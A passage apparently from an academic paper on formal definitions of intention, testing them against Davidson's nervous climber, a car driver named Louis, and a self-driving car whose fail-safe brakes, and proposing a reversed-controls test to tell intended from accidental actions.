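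These definitions leave out how the agent expects to reach the result, which a plan includes. In Simari and Parsons' terms, a plan comes with the sequence of states that the agent expects to pass through, and Louis left that sequence when he lost control. We could therefore require an intentional result to come about roughly as planned, but it is hard to decide how closely it must match the plan. If someone pushes a man off a bridge to drown him and he dies by hitting a pillar on the way down, few people would call the killing an accident.

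### The climber who lets go

Davidson describes a climber who thinks of dropping his companion to save himself. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go of the rope by accident. Comparing what happened with a plan doesn't show that the movement was unintentional, because letting go is what he was thinking of doing. Davidson used the case to show that a reason to do something can cause a person to do it unintentionally. For the movement to be intentional, the reason has to cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

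Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that he did not intend to let go because, they claim, he had no alternative once he was upset. If he had stayed calm and let go at the same moment, he would have had another option and would have intended to let go. His beliefs, his utilities and the result could be the same in both cases, which would then differ only in the actions available to him.

Listing only one action needs a justification. The obvious one is that the climber could no longer control his hands, but that is nearly what we wanted to use the definition to find out. A modeller who already believes the climber let go by accident will list one action, and one who believes he let go on purpose will list two, so the definition reflects the modeller's judgement without explaining it. The epileptic seizure is easier because a doctor can establish, without asking what the patient intended, that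 the patient could not have prevented it.

Guaranteeing the outcome doesn't separate the two cases either. If the climber had known he was safe whatever he did, he would never have thought of letting go, so he would not have become upset and would have held on. Guaranteeing his survival changes his behaviour, so by Ward and colleagues' behavioural test he let go intending to save himself.

The test used on the thermostat works better because it changes what each movement does. Suppose the climber knows that the rope runs through a clamp that releases it when he squeezes and holds it when he opens his hand. If he had decided to drop his companion, he would squeeze, but if he lost his grip through nerves, he would still open his hand and so save the other man. Louis would likewise fail to adapt if someone reversed his steering and told him about it, because he was no longer steering towards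 anything.

This gives the modeller a way to choose the list of actions. An alternative belongs on the list if the agent would have taken it had it served the agent's aim better. The rule accounts for the callous Louis, the Louis who recognises his uncle too late, and the climber. But it is too strict for habits. A driver who brakes on purpose might press the same pedal from habit even after a mechanic had swapped the pedals and warned her.

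Machines can have accidents like the climber's. Suppose a car's planning program calculates that the car should brake for a pedestrian, but the calculation overheats the processor and a fail-safe applies the brakes. The car's log records the best action in that state, and nothing in an MDP distinguishes this from ordinary braking. Investigators with the software could run it in a simulator where the brake control speeds the car up and the accelerator slows it down, and give the planner the new transition probabilities. The car would use the accelerator if the planner had been in control, but would apply the brakes and speed up if the fail-safe had been.
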